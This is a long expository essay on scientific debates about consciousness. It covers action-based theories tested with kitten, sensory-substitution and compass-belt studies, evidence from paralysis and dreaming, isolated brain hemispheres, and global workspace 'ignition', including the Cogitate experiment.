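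In 1970, Hein and colleagues tested whether riding in the basket had simply made the passive kittens reluctant to move. They covered one eye at a time, so that each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens later passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking and failed it with the other, which a general reluctance to move can't explain. Hein also reported that kittens can't learn to guide a reaching paw by sight until they can guide their walking by sight.

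Other researchers found the original result hard to repeat. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues gave passive kittens something interesting to watch, toy cars going round a track, and these kittens learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one. So did kittens that could make a go-cart move by lifting their heads. Kittens that had similar exposure to light but less reason to pay attention did not. Walk and colleagues concluded that the passive kittens in the carousel had failed to learn because they lacked attention, not because they weren't walking. But their own kittens could still move their heads and eyes, so the experiment shows only that walking is unnecessary. It doesn't show that a completely passive animal could learn.

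Later findings also challenged Held's experiments on adults. In those experiments, people who looked through a prism that shifted everything sideways learned to correct for it if they moved their own hands, but not if an experimenter moved their hands for them. Several later teams found no difference between active and passive movement, and some found that people could adapt without moving at all. By the late 1970s most researchers thought that active movement helps people adapt but isn't essential.

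The kitten results therefore support a modest version of the claim about development, that learning to guide behaviour by sight requires some active engagement, possibly including attention. They provide little evidence about experience, because a passive kitten may have seen the drop perfectly well without having learned how to respond to it.

### Seeing through the skin

In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues reported that blind people could use a television camera to recognise objects by touch. The device turned the camera's picture into a pattern of vibration on a grid of 400 vibrators against the person's back. When the camera was fixed, users mostly failed to identify what was in front of it. When they could move it themselves, they learned to identify objects and came to perceive them as out in front rather than on their skin. They could switch to vibrators on the forehead without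 relearning. Once, when the camera's zoom made the image suddenly grow, a well-trained user threw up his arms and leaned back, although the vibrations were on his back.

O'Regan and Noë regard the difference that moving the camera made as direct confirmation of their theory. But the comparison with a fixed camera shows only that movement matters, not that the perceiver has to control it. A moving camera provides more information whoever moves it, because it shows an object from several angles and makes up for a coarse picture. A fairer comparison would give a second person the same vibrations from a camera that someone else was moving, as the carousel gave both kittens the same view.

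It is also unclear whether the users had visual experiences. They were disappointed to feel no emotion at pictures of people they loved. O'Regan and Noë suggest that such emotions depend on the senses through which people first formed their attachments. They think the device provides some aspects of seeing but lacks others, such as colour. In *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies*, König, Schumann and colleagues (2016) mention another interpretation, that using the device is like reading. A practised reader attends to the story but still sees the letters. Users could likewise still feel the vibrations as touch, for example if they itched.

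A much simpler device shows how movement can reveal distance. Charles Lenay gave blind or blindfolded people a single light sensor that beeped or vibrated when it pointed straight at a lamp. Suppose the sensor is on the forearm and the lamp is directly in front of the shoulder. If *a* is how far the upper arm has swung forward from the line of the shoulders, and *b* is the angle at the elbow, the lamp's distance *L*, measured in upper-arm lengths, is:

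*L* = sin *a* + cos *a* × tan(*b* − *a*)

As the upper arm swings forward by 30 degrees, a person pointing at a lamp one length away has to open the elbow from 45 to 60 degrees to keep the signal on. For a lamp two lengths away, the elbow has to open from about 63 to 90 degrees. The way the arm has to move therefore carries information about distance, which a single beep does not. Users soon stopped noticing the signals and felt that an object was in front of them, sometimes even between beeps.

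This is the best case for the view that the laws of movement determine what an experience is like, since the same laws produced a similar experience whether the signal was a sound or a vibration anywhere on the body. It still doesn't show that action is part of the experience, because the users' brains had learned the laws, and that knowledge, once active, might have produced the sense of an object by itself.

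### A belt that points north

People can also learn a relation between movement and sensation that no human sense provides. König and colleagues built a belt with 30 vibrating units. The unit facing magnetic north vibrates, so the vibration moves around the waist as the wearer turns. Nine people wore the belt all their waking hours for seven weeks, while five others did similar outdoor training without one.

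Eight of the nine wearers reported a new sense of space, and one said that space was getting "wider and deeper". None came to feel magnetism. The wearers also trusted their navigation more, but they did not become significantly better at finding their way back to a starting point after walking a winding path.

The physiological evidence is weaker than it first appears. König and colleagues expected more REM sleep early in training, as a sign that the wearers were learning a skill, and found it on the first night. They also expected a stronger sleep rhythm at 12 to 16 cycles a second, but it became weaker. Brain scans before and after training differed in areas involved in movement, but these changes did not differ significantly between the wearers and the controls, so they may not have resulted from wearing the belt.

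A larger study did find better navigation. In *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation*, Schmidt, König and colleagues (2023) trained 27 people with the belt for six weeks and then let them explore a virtual city while wearing it. Compared with 26 people who had neither belt nor training, the wearers' median error in pointing towards buildings was about 10 degrees smaller, and their median time for finding a route was 44 seconds shorter. Both differences were small relative to the variation between people. The wearers were also far better at pointing north, as expected, since nobody had told the control group where north was.

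Schmidt and colleagues did not assign people to the groups at random, and participants knew whether they had a belt. Each person pointed at buildings more than a hundred times, and the main statistical tests treated every answer as a separate observation, which makes the results look more certain than they are. In earlier studies, people who explored a virtual city with the belt but without the training showed no significant benefit.

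The belt studies tentatively support the claim that action shapes perception, but the evidence is mostly the wearers' own reports. Those reports could partly reflect expectation, since the wearers were enthusiastic volunteers who answered weekly questions about how the belt had changed their sense of space. Even if the reports are accurate, a brain-based theorist can say that seven weeks of new sensations changed the wearers' brains, which then produced a different experience.

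In all these experiments, people and animals acted in the world and changed their brains at the same time. The claim that action is part of experience therefore depends mainly on O'Regan and Noë's argument that action explains the character of experience better than brain activity does. To separate the effects of acting from those of brain changes, researchers need cases in which a brain with the relevant knowledge is active while the body can't act on anything, as in paralysis or dreaming.

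## Consciousness when the body cannot act

If acting in the world is part of experience, experience should fade when a person stops acting. Noë has compared consciousness to dancing, which is something a person does rather than something that happens inside them. A completely paralysed person can't dance, but if they can still see, think and feel pain, then consciousness doesn't require bodily movement as dancing does.

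O'Regan and Noë's theory can explain how people see while keeping still, but paralysis is harder to explain, because a paralyzed person's view would stay the same however hard they tried to move.

### An anaesthetist under curare

Curare, a plant poison, paralyses people by blocking the signals from their nerves to their muscles. When anaesthetists began using it in the 1930s and 1940s, some thought it also made patients unconscious, so they gave them only a local anaesthetic or none. The anaesthetist Scott Smith let his colleagues paralyse him to find out whether curare causes unconsciousness.

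According to Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself*, the infusion began at 2:11 pm on 10 January 1946. By 2:20 Smith could no longer speak, though he could nod and twitch his fingers. By 2:26 he couldn't breathe on his own or open his eyes, but he still signalled correct answers to questions and could feel pain. When his colleagues lifted his eyelids, he saw double because his eyes couldn't move. Over the next twenty minutes he lost his remaining voluntary movements. His colleagues put a breathing tube down his throat at 2:45 and began to reverse the paralysis at 2:51. They published the experiment in 1947 and reported that the drug had not affected his mind.

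Smith's memory is the evidence that he was conscious during the minutes when he couldn't signal at all. Thirty years later he still recalled feeling that he was drowning and "would give anything to be able to take one deep breath". People can misremember how something felt, but they are unlikely to remember events from a time when they were unconscious. In 1993 George Topulos, Robert Lansing and Robert Banzett reported that paralysed volunteers answered questions promptly and corrected an experimenter who misunderstood them. These volunteers could move enough to answer, so they were slightly less helpless than Smith, but the evidence that they were conscious didn't depend on later recall.

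Smith could still hear his colleagues and feel pain, so his case is good evidence that experience can continue without movement, but it is no evidence that experience can continue without sensory input.

### Seeing with paralysed eyes

O'Regan and Noë developed their theory mainly for vision, so paralysed eyes provide a more direct test of it. Whitham, Fitzgibbon and colleagues (2011), in *Visual experiences during paralysis*, paralysed six awake volunteers with a curare-like drug and held their eyelids open with a soft probe. Electrodes confirmed that their eyes weren't moving. Vision seemed normal to all six, though one noticed that parts of the scene had partly faded. An image that stays perfectly still on the retina disappears within seconds, so some fading isn't surprising. The ventilator and the heartbeat probably jolted the volunteers' heads enough to prevent more.

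The volunteers then tried to look left and right. Under the subtraction that von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed, a motionless light should seem to move the way a volunteer tries to look. Suppose a volunteer tries to turn their eyes to the right at 10 degrees per second. The drift predicted from the efference copy is −10. The eyes don't move, so the sensed motion is 0, and the residual is 0 − (−10) = 10, which is motion to the right. In a dark room, four of the six volunteers saw the light move this way, and three could steer it well enough to draw circles, triangles and a spiral.

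In a lit room, only one volunteer saw the surroundings move. Whitham and colleagues think that a full, motionless scene overrides the efference copy. Four of the others had a different illusion. When they tried to look at a face off to one side, it seemed as clear as if they were looking straight at it. The researchers tested whether sharp vision really extended that far by holding up an unfamiliar sentence, and one volunteer could read only a few words in the middle.

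O'Regan and Noë could cite this illusion in support of their view that people seem to see a detailed scene partly because they know they can look at any part of it. But the volunteers couldn't look at the faces. They had only the attempt and the expectation, and a brain-based theorist would locate both in the brain. The experiment therefore supports the idea that knowledge about movement shapes what people see, but counts against the idea that seeing requires the movement itself.

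### Locked-in patients and dreamers

Damage to the brainstem can cause locked-in syndrome, in which a person is awake but can move only their eyelids and their eyes, usually only up and down. Some patients live like this for years and hold conversations by blinking, so they are certainly conscious. This makes it unlikely that experience persists only briefly after a person loses the ability to act. A defender of the action-based view could suggest that explanation for the results of a drug experiment, which lasts only minutes.

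Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020), in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, see every reason to think that patients who have lost even these movements are still conscious. Otherwise, losing the ability to blink would have to end consciousness even though losing nearly every other movement had not.

Guillain–Barré syndrome is a disease of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. In severe cases, patients lose all movement and much of their sensation, and their condition can resemble brain death. Some who recovered remembered being vividly conscious, in an altered state, while completely paralysed, but others were confused and remembered little. Bayne and colleagues add that if the condition persists, the sleep-wake cycle breaks down and recordings of brain activity become harder to interpret. Long isolation may therefore disturb experience, even if a short period doesn't end it.

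Dreaming is a far more common example. During dreams, the brain blocks most sensory signals and inhibits the neurons that drive the muscles, so people dream of running while lying still. Dreams are still experiences even if, as a defender might reply, the lack of correction from the senses makes them less stable than waking perception.

*Hearing impairment and nightmares* describes a 2011 study by Ursula Voss and colleagues on the dreams of people who had been paraplegic, or deaf and unable to speak, since birth. The participants with paraplegia dreamed of moving as often as people without a disability did, and the deaf participants described talking and hearing in their dreams. The study suggests that people can experience making a movement they have never made. It doesn't show that someone who had never acted could dream, because people with paraplegia can usually move their heads and arms,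 and have watched other people walk.

### Islands of awareness

In all these cases, the brain keeps some connection to the body or can regain one. Bayne and colleagues ask whether experience could occur with no such connection. They use the term "island of awareness" for a stream of experience that sensory input doesn't shape and movement can't express, and they consider three places where one might occur.

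One case is a whole brain outside its body. In 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues removed the brains of pigs up to four hours after death and connected them to a system that supplied oxygen and nutrients. Neurons worked again for several hours and some synapses were active, but there was no brain-wide activity. The solution contained a drug that suppresses neural activity, so the experiment doesn't show what such a brain could do without the drug.

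Another candidate is a brain hemisphere that surgeons have disconnected to stop severe epilepsy. In this operation, called hemispherotomy, they cut the damaged hemisphere's connections to the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The other hemisphere keeps the patient conscious. The last candidate is a cerebral organoid, a small structure that researchers grow from stem cells and that resembles parts of a developing brain.

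A conscious pig brain or hemisphere would show that experience doesn't require current interaction with the world, though both developed in an animal that had interacted with it. An organoid has never interacted with the world, so a conscious organoid would show that past interaction isn't necessary either.

An island of awareness would be hard to recognise because it can't report anything. Bayne and colleagues suggest measuring how complex its activity is, for example after a magnetic pulse. A published response, *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* (2020), questions whether they still mean subjective experience by "awareness" if such a measure is supposed to show whether an island has it.

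In practice, some supposed measures of consciousness also partly measure muscle activity. Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026), in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, trained a classifier to tell normal waking from deep sedation using EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity, then tested it on recordings from six people who were awake but paralysed. The classifier labelled every five-second stretch as unaware when it used a common measure of signal complexity, but labelled 93 per cent correctly when it used the strength of the alpha rhythm (roughly 8 to 12 cycles a second). Muscles near the electrodes add fast, irregular signals to the recording, and paralysis removes these signals, so a reading that suggests unconsciousness may mean only that the muscles are still.

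### Recordings from disconnected hemispheres

The most direct evidence about a possible island comes from Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*. They examined EEG recordings from ten awake children before and after surgery. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large part of a hemisphere in the other three. The later recordings were made about seven months to three years after the operation.

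The isolated cortex produced large, slow waves of fewer than two cycles a second. Colombo and colleagues also measured how steeply the strength of the signal falls from slow frequencies to fast ones. The fall is steeper in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in waking, and it became steeper in the isolated cortex of all ten children. The researchers compared the results with recordings from 44 children without neurological abnormalities who had fallen asleep during a daytime test. The isolated cortex resembled the deeper stages of non-REM sleep, while the connected cortex on the other side resembled waking. This measure used only frequencies up to 20 cycles a second, so it is less likely to be distorted by the muscle signals that caused errors in the classifier in Halder and colleagues' study.

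The isolated cortex's activity only partly matched normal deep sleep. Its slow waves were smaller and longer, and it lacked sleep spindles, which are brief bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Even before surgery, activity on the damaged side had looked more like light sleep than full waking.

Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex was probably absent or reduced. They advise caution, because slow waves don't always mean unconsciousness. In a recent survey of sleep studies, people reported no experience in about 70 per cent of cases from the deepest stage of non-REM sleep, but they did report some in a substantial minority. People with the genetic disorder Angelman syndrome can be awake and conscious while their brains produce strong slow waves. Nineteen scalp electrodes could also miss a small region with more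 wakeful activity.

Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy and could analyse the isolated hemisphere in eight. The default-mode network is a set of brain regions that become more active together during daydreaming and remembering. These regions still fluctuated together in the isolated hemispheres, but their usual opposition to other regions was weaker. Bauer and colleagues think this network is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, so on their view its activity alone does not show that a hemisphere is conscious. The network can also persist in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, so their result is compatible with the slow waves. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues,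 2020), an earlier study of two children, found activity like that of patients with severely reduced consciousness.

Even if the isolated hemispheres are unconscious, their inability to act may not be the reason. The surgery also cuts them off from the brainstem and thalamus, which keep the cortex awake. The other hemisphere lost its connections to the isolated one but kept those to the brainstem and thalamus, and its activity didn't slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues therefore attribute the slow waves mainly to the loss of input from below the cortex. Smith still had that input and remained conscious while unable to move.

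Which islands could be conscious depends on what the deeper structures contribute. If the brainstem only switches the cortex on, electrical stimulation might do the same, and an isolated hemisphere could become conscious. Bayne and colleagues compare this possibility to a forest fire that lightning started but a cigarette could have started just as well. But if brainstem activity is itself part of what produces experience, as Merker's theory implies, an isolated hemisphere could never be conscious, though an isolated whole brain might be.

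### Replies from action-based theories

A defender can say that past engagement is enough. Smith had spent his life moving around, and people who lose their sight can still dream in pictures. Dreams provide some evidence that bodily history matters. *Body representation in dreams of congenital and early-life amputees* compared adults born without a limb with adults who had lost one early in life. Those born without the limb were the least likely to dream of having an intact body. Among those who had lost a limb, people who lost it later dreamed of an intact body more often.

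This supports the claim that the body people have lived in shapes their experience. But Smith's past movements can affect his present experience only through what they left behind, presumably in his brain. Suppose someone built an exact copy of his brain, with the same connections but no past. If the copy would be conscious too, the history matters only as the usual way of producing such a brain. If the copy would not be conscious, the defender has to explain how history can make this difference when the two brains are physically identical.

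Another reply is that paralysed people are still acting, because they can try to move. Blokland, Spyrou and colleagues (2015), in *Detection of attempted movement from the EEG during neuromuscular block*, looked for signs of such attempts in the brain activity of paralysed volunteers. People can also feel these attempts. In an experiment quoted in *Conscious Action/Zombie Action*, Simon Gandevia and colleagues paralysed themselves and tried to move their limbs. They felt intense effort, as if pushing something very heavy, and sometimes felt the limb drift in the opposite direction. But trying to bend a paralysed finger changes nothing that the finger's receptors could detect, so the attempt involves no working sensorimotor contingency. A defender who counts the attempt alone as engagement with the world is locating the action inside the brain. Also, Smith presumably didn't lose consciousness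 whenever he stopped trying.

Under curare, the body also continues to regulate itself, with the heart still beating and the brain still monitoring the blood. Researchers once thought that people felt breathless only when their breathing muscles contracted, because people under curare could tolerate long breath-holds. Banzett, Lansing and colleagues (1990), in *Air hunger from increased PCO2 persists after complete neuromuscular block in humans*, found that raising the level of carbon dioxide still produced an urgent need for air in completely paralysed people. The feeling therefore doesn't require muscle contraction, but it may well require a living body whose chemistry the brain monitors. Paralysis can't refute Thompson's version of enactivism, which gives self-maintenance a central role, because a paralysed body still maintains itself. To test that version, researchers would need a conscious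 brain that no longer regulated a body, and they haven't found one.

The most defensible reply is that action explains where consciousness came from but isn't required at every moment. Godfrey-Smith's account and the theory of unlimited associative learning already take this position, so both can allow that an animal feels something while lying still. The drawback is that such a theory rivals brain-based theories only in explaining how Smith came to have a brain that could produce his experience at 2:45 pm, not in explaining what produces that experience.

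Paralysis and dreaming are strong evidence against the claim that experience needs continuing movement. They do not test claims about development or evolution, because everyone in these studies had grown up interacting with the world. A conscious organoid would be evidence against the developmental claim. Some organoids already produce electrical waves that resemble features of a premature baby's brain activity, but nobody has shown that an organoid feels anything. Even a conscious organoid would not refute the evolutionary claim, because its cells would come from an animal whose ancestors had been moving for hundreds of millions of years.

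## Sudden ignition in the global workspace

Scott Smith could not move under curare, but his brain could still share information within itself. According to global workspace theory, this kind of sharing makes a person conscious of something.

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in 1988, starting from a contrast between unconscious and conscious processes. Many specialised unconscious processes, such as those that recognise faces or keep a walker balanced, run at the same time. Conscious thought is slower and deals with very little at once, but people can describe what they are conscious of, remember it, plan around it and use it for almost anything else. Baars compared the mind to a theatre in which a spotlight picks out one actor and a large audience watches from the dark. The audience stands for the unconscious processes, which all receive whatever is in the spotlight.

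Starting in 1998, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a biological version of the theory. *Bayesian theories of consciousness* describes their workspace as a network of densely connected neurons whose long fibres link the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to the parietal cortex, further back. Information becomes conscious when it enters this network.

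### From a flash to a brain-wide state

Dehaene (2026), in *La temporalité du traitement conscient*, a lecture at the Collège de France, gives approximate times for each stage. Suppose a word flashes on a screen for a twentieth of a second:

1. In the first 100 milliseconds, signals sweep forward from the eyes through the visual areas.
2. Between 100 and 200 milliseconds, neighbouring areas exchange signals in local loops. The brain is already working out what the letters are, but the person isn't yet aware of the word.
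3. Between 200 and 300 milliseconds, higher areas send signals back that amplify the activity in the visual areas.
4. Between 300 and 600 milliseconds, the feedback sustains activity across distant regions, which keeps the word available to memory and speech after it has left the screen.

Ignition is the change from local processing to this self-sustaining activity. If the feedback is too weak, the activity fades and the person misses the word. Only some of the workspace neurons fire during an ignition, and which ones fire determines what the person is conscious of. Dehaene (2026) notes in *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, another lecture in the series, that all the workspace neurons firing together would cause epilepsy.

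The theory also predicts a bottleneck, because the workspace holds only one thing at a time. A second stimulus that arrives while the first occupies the workspace is delayed or lost. Dehaene describes an experiment in which people judged a sound and then a letter that appeared while they were still busy with the sound. They thought the letter had appeared at about the time they finished with the sound, apparently unaware of the delay.

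### How a smooth cause can have a sudden effect

Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux simulated such a network in 2003 and found that it switched abruptly between unconscious and conscious processing. A much simpler equation shows why feedback can produce a switch:

dx/dt = −x + S(wx + I)

S(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u − 0.5)/0.1))

Here *x* is the activity of the workspace, *I* is the input from the senses, and *w* is the strength of the feedback. The term −*x* makes activity die away when nothing drives it. The function *S* describes how strongly the neurons respond to their total input. They hardly respond when it is well below 0.5 and respond almost fully when it is well above.

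With strong feedback (*w* = 1), an input of 0.17 leaves a resting network with an activity of about 0.07, while an input of 0.19 raises it almost to 1. Below a critical input of about 0.181, activity settles at a low level. Above it, activity feeds back and produces more activity until the neurons can respond no further. Even this sudden rise takes time, and the network passes through every value in between.

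Once the activity is high, it stays high even if the input returns to zero. This resembles the last stage of ignition, in which the brain keeps representing a word after it has disappeared. In the equation, only inhibition, represented by an input below about −0.18, can switch the activity off. The brain must also have some way to switch it off, since people eventually stop being conscious of the word.

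With weak feedback, activity rises gradually with input instead of switching on suddenly. When *w* = 0.2, activity is 0.25 at an input of 0.34, 0.5 at 0.40, and 0.75 at 0.46. The dividing line is *w* = 0.4. The steepest slope of *S* is 2.5, so a small rise in activity produces a further rise at most 2.5*w* times as large. If *w* is below 0.4, each further rise is smaller than the last, and these rises die out.

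The switch is smaller than its full size when the feedback first passes this value. The table shows what happens as the input slowly increases from zero.

| Feedback *w* | Input at which activity jumps | Activity just before | Activity just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No jump | – | – |
| 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | Almost 1 |

Just above 0.4, the jump is too small to notice, so a switch can develop gradually. If feedback strengthened a little in each generation, animals with a dramatic switch could descend from animals with none, even though no generation differed much from the one before.

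### Words that people see or miss entirely

In *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, Sergent and Dehaene (2004) used the attentional blink to test the prediction that the transition to consciousness is sudden. When two targets appear in a rapid stream of stimuli, attending to the first often makes people miss the second if it follows within about 400 milliseconds. In the version that Dehaene describes, participants had to identify the first target, a string such as XOOX or OXXO, and the second was a number word such as "cinq". They then rated how visible the word had been.

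The scale had 21 steps, with labels only at the ends, "not seen" and "maximum visibility." People's ratings clustered near the two ends, even though they could have chosen the middle whenever a word seemed faint. During the blink, they either identified the word as well as they did outside the blink or did not detect it at all.

In 2005 Claire Sergent and colleagues recorded brain activity during the same kind of task. For about the first 180 milliseconds, the response to the second word was the same whether or not people saw it. The responses diverged at about 270 milliseconds, and by 436 milliseconds there was a wave of activity only when people saw the word. The same was true of a later wave, called the P3b, at about 576 milliseconds. Some fairly late responses survived even when people missed the word, so the brain had processed it considerably even though it did not enter the workspace.

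However, an average response can rise steeply without any jump. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, therefore looked at how much the response varied between trials. Suppose a faint sound produces an activity of 10 on half the trials and 0 on the others. The average is 5, the same as if the sound produced about 5 every time, but the responses vary much more. A switch should make responses most variable near the threshold of hearing, where the same sound sometimes triggers it and sometimes doesn't.

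Researchers played vowels in continuous noise to 20 people, who rated each vowel's audibility on a continuous scale. Ratings varied most when the vowel was seven to nine decibels weaker than the noise, forming one cluster near 0 per cent and another above 50 per cent. A model with gradual responses best fitted brain activity for the first 250 milliseconds, and a model with two separate states fitted best for most of the period between 250 and 700 milliseconds. The two-state model also predicted fairly well which vowels people would report hearing, although the researchers had not used the reports to fit it.

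Making a report is a yes-or-no decision, so it could have produced the two states. In another session, the same people heard the sounds while doing unrelated tasks, and the two states still appeared. Participants were occasionally asked what was on their minds, and their brain activity after the preceding sound predicted better than chance whether they would mention it. Reporting therefore probably didn't cause the switch. It is less clear that the switch marks the start of experience, because someone doing mental arithmetic may still faintly hear a vowel.

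Along with the jump, the experiment also found gradation: above the threshold, louder sounds produced stronger activity and higher ratings. This looks like experience becoming richer once it is present. The evidence for all-or-none perception concerns only how a sound first enters experience.

### Brief glimpses

Other researchers have found intermediate experiences. In a reply to Sergent and Dehaene, *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, Overgaard, Rote and colleagues (2006) compared ways of reporting experience during a visual task and concluded that perception varies continuously in clarity. Such studies commonly use the Perceptual Awareness Scale, whose four steps are "no experience", "brief glimpse", "almost clear experience" and "clear experience". People use the middle steps, and their accuracy typically rises with each step.

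The brain's response can be graded too. In *Neural electrophysiological correlates of detection and identification awareness*, Chiara Tagliabue and colleagues showed people light and dark gratings and had them rate their awareness on this scale. The visual awareness negativity, a brain response that begins about 200 milliseconds after a stimulus, grew steadily stronger from the lowest rating to the highest. A two-state account would more naturally predict one large step. But the researchers averaged many trials at each rating, and the averages could rise smoothly if a larger share of trials at higher ratings had a full response.

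The scale probably affects the results. People may be unsure what the unlabelled middle of a 21-step scale means and choose the ends instead. Labelling a step "brief glimpse" makes the middle clearer, but may also encourage people to sort their experiences into the labelled categories. Neither scale is neutral, and agreement between results from the same scale doesn't remove its bias.

Even an honest rating of "brief glimpse" is ambiguous. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* points out that the person may have been partly conscious of the picture, or fully conscious of a degraded one. Current methods can't tell these possibilities apart. In the second case, only the content is indistinct, as with the speckled hen.

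### Colours, numbers and scenes

Bert Windey and colleagues showed people coloured digits and asked them to judge either the digit's colour or its numerical value. *Development of emergent processes and threshold of consciousness with levels of processing* reports that accuracy and awareness ratings rose more gradually for colour than for number. The researchers concluded that simple features such as colour enter consciousness gradually, while meanings and categories enter it all at once, which they called the level-of-processing hypothesis. *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon* (Windey and Cleeremans, 2015) therefore treats the gradual and sudden accounts as compatible.

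This could explain much of the disagreement, since Sergent and Dehaene used number words and Tagliabue used gratings. People can easily see a red as washed out, but it is hard to half-understand that a digit is a seven. The slopes alone don't prove this, though, because the average would also rise slowly if each colour were either seen or missed and the chance of seeing it rose slowly with exposure time. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need the spread of individual trials, as in the experiment with vowels.

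The methods of making a stimulus hard to see also differ. The attentional blink takes attention away from a word that would otherwise be clearly visible, so the word may look normal when people do notice it. A very short exposure weakens the stimulus itself, which may therefore look weak even when noticed. But manipulating attention doesn't always produce all-or-none results. *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load* (2026) found that people's awareness of the general content of a scene became more graded when a second task was more demanding.

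Workspace theorists can accommodate many graded results with the partial awareness hypothesis, in which each feature of a stimulus can enter consciousness separately. A person might see a word's colour and a few letters without its meaning. The experience would seem intermediate even if each feature were either fully conscious or not conscious at all. *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word* (2026) provides some support. People saw a word flash briefly before a mask covered it. Hearing a related word afterwards made them better at detecting and identifying the hidden word, but no better at telling whether it was in capitals. The word's meaning had apparently reached consciousness without that visual detail.

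*Weak experiences sufficient for creating illusory figures* (2017) argues that experience as a whole comes in degrees, and not only because people see more or fewer features. It found that even weakly experienced illusory figures changed how people saw real lines. This result is harder to explain with the partial awareness hypothesis, because an illusory figure arises from the arrangement of its parts. But a feature-based theorist could count the figure's overall shape as another feature.

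An experiment that Sébastien Marti and Dehaene published in 2017 suggests that a gradual process precedes a sudden one. People saw 12 images at nine a second and had to report the one in a green frame. At about 170 milliseconds, the brain partly amplified several candidate images. At about 370 milliseconds, it selected one in an all-or-none way that matched what people reported, including their mistakes. Dehaene identifies the later selection with access to the workspace. A theorist who locates experience in the earlier visual activity could accept these results and conclude that experience is graded and only access to it is sudden.

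### When nobody has to report anything

The P3b, which once seemed the best sign of ignition, depends heavily on the task. Cohen, Dembski and colleagues (2024), in *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing*, showed people masked faces. In some blocks participants reported whether they had seen a face, and in others they only watched for a rare green circle. The P3b disappeared when they didn't have to report the faces. An earlier response, between 250 and 300 milliseconds, tracked awareness in both conditions, and Dehaene notes that it still changed abruptly with the visibility of the face.

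He takes this as evidence that ignition is real and that the P3b reflects what people do with an experience once they have it. That is reasonable, but Cohen and colleagues also found that the sustained pattern of activity, which is central to ignition, appeared only when people had to report. Dehaene cites a 2026 reanalysis of three other experiments by Brendan Hutchinson and colleagues, which found sustained patterns after 200 milliseconds whenever people were aware of a picture, even without a report. For now, there is better evidence for the abrupt change than for the sustained state that is supposed to follow it.

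### The Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate Consortium tested ignition in an "adversarial collaboration", in which supporters of rival theories and neutral researchers agreed in advance on the experiment and on which results would count against each theory. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature*. The 256 participants included 34 patients with epilepsy who had electrodes inside their skulls.

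Participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They looked for particular targets in some categories and could ignore the others. Workspace theorists predicted a burst of prefrontal activity 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a picture appeared, and another when it disappeared. The workspace would be quiet between these bursts, although the person's experience of the picture might continue. Integrated information theory predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the picture did.

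The first burst occurred, and during it prefrontal activity distinguished faces from objects with about 70 per cent accuracy, even when both were irrelevant to the task, but only for about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. In the visual areas further back, accuracy was above 95 per cent and lasted roughly as long as the picture. The predicted burst at the end was almost entirely missing. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the expected pattern in the main analysis. A further search found one with a burst at both ends, but the bursts came earlier than predicted. The method could find such a pattern, because it did so at ten electrodes in visual areas.

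Prefrontal activity also carried little information about detail. The researchers could tell which way a face was turned from activity in the visual areas but not from the electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, though the participants could presumably see the difference. Integrated information theory failed one of its main tests, because the researchers did not find the sustained synchrony it predicted at the back of the brain.

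### Did the missing burst refute ignition?

*GNW theoretical framework*, a reply from workspace theorists, emphasises the burst at the start, which occurred regardless of how long the picture lasted or whether it mattered for the task. It also points out that every picture was clearly visible, so the experiment couldn't compare conscious with unconscious processing, the theory's main subject. Both points are fair, but they don't explain why there was no burst when the picture disappeared, since going from a face to a blank screen also changes what people see.

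Dehaene says the second burst was not a core prediction, because it depends on where attention is. He suggests that participants were aware of each picture only briefly and then thought about something else, so they didn't consciously notice it disappear. He argues that recordings from human brains are too coarse to show the missing detail. In monkeys that were only watching, recordings from groups of prefrontal neurons showed which of 10 to 15 pictures the animals were seeing, even when five appeared in half a second.

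In *Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period*, Lepauvre, Engeser and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation about attention. They played a tone when a picture appeared or disappeared, and measured how quickly people responded to the tone. If the picture occupied the workspace, the response should have been slower. The appearance of a picture reliably delayed the response, even when the picture was irrelevant. Its disappearance had a much weaker and less consistent effect.

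This supports the claim that pictures occupy the workspace briefly, and explains why the second burst might be missing. But it makes the theory's account of experience less clear. If experience lasts only as long as the burst, a person looking at a face for a second and a half stops seeing it after a fraction of that time, which few people would say matches their own experience. If experience continues while the workspace is quiet, as the original prediction allowed, the theory still has to explain why it ends when the picture does. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2026) reviews other recordings from inside the skull and favours a simpler interpretation, in which areas at the back of the brain hold what a person sees and the frontal cortex briefly helps select it.

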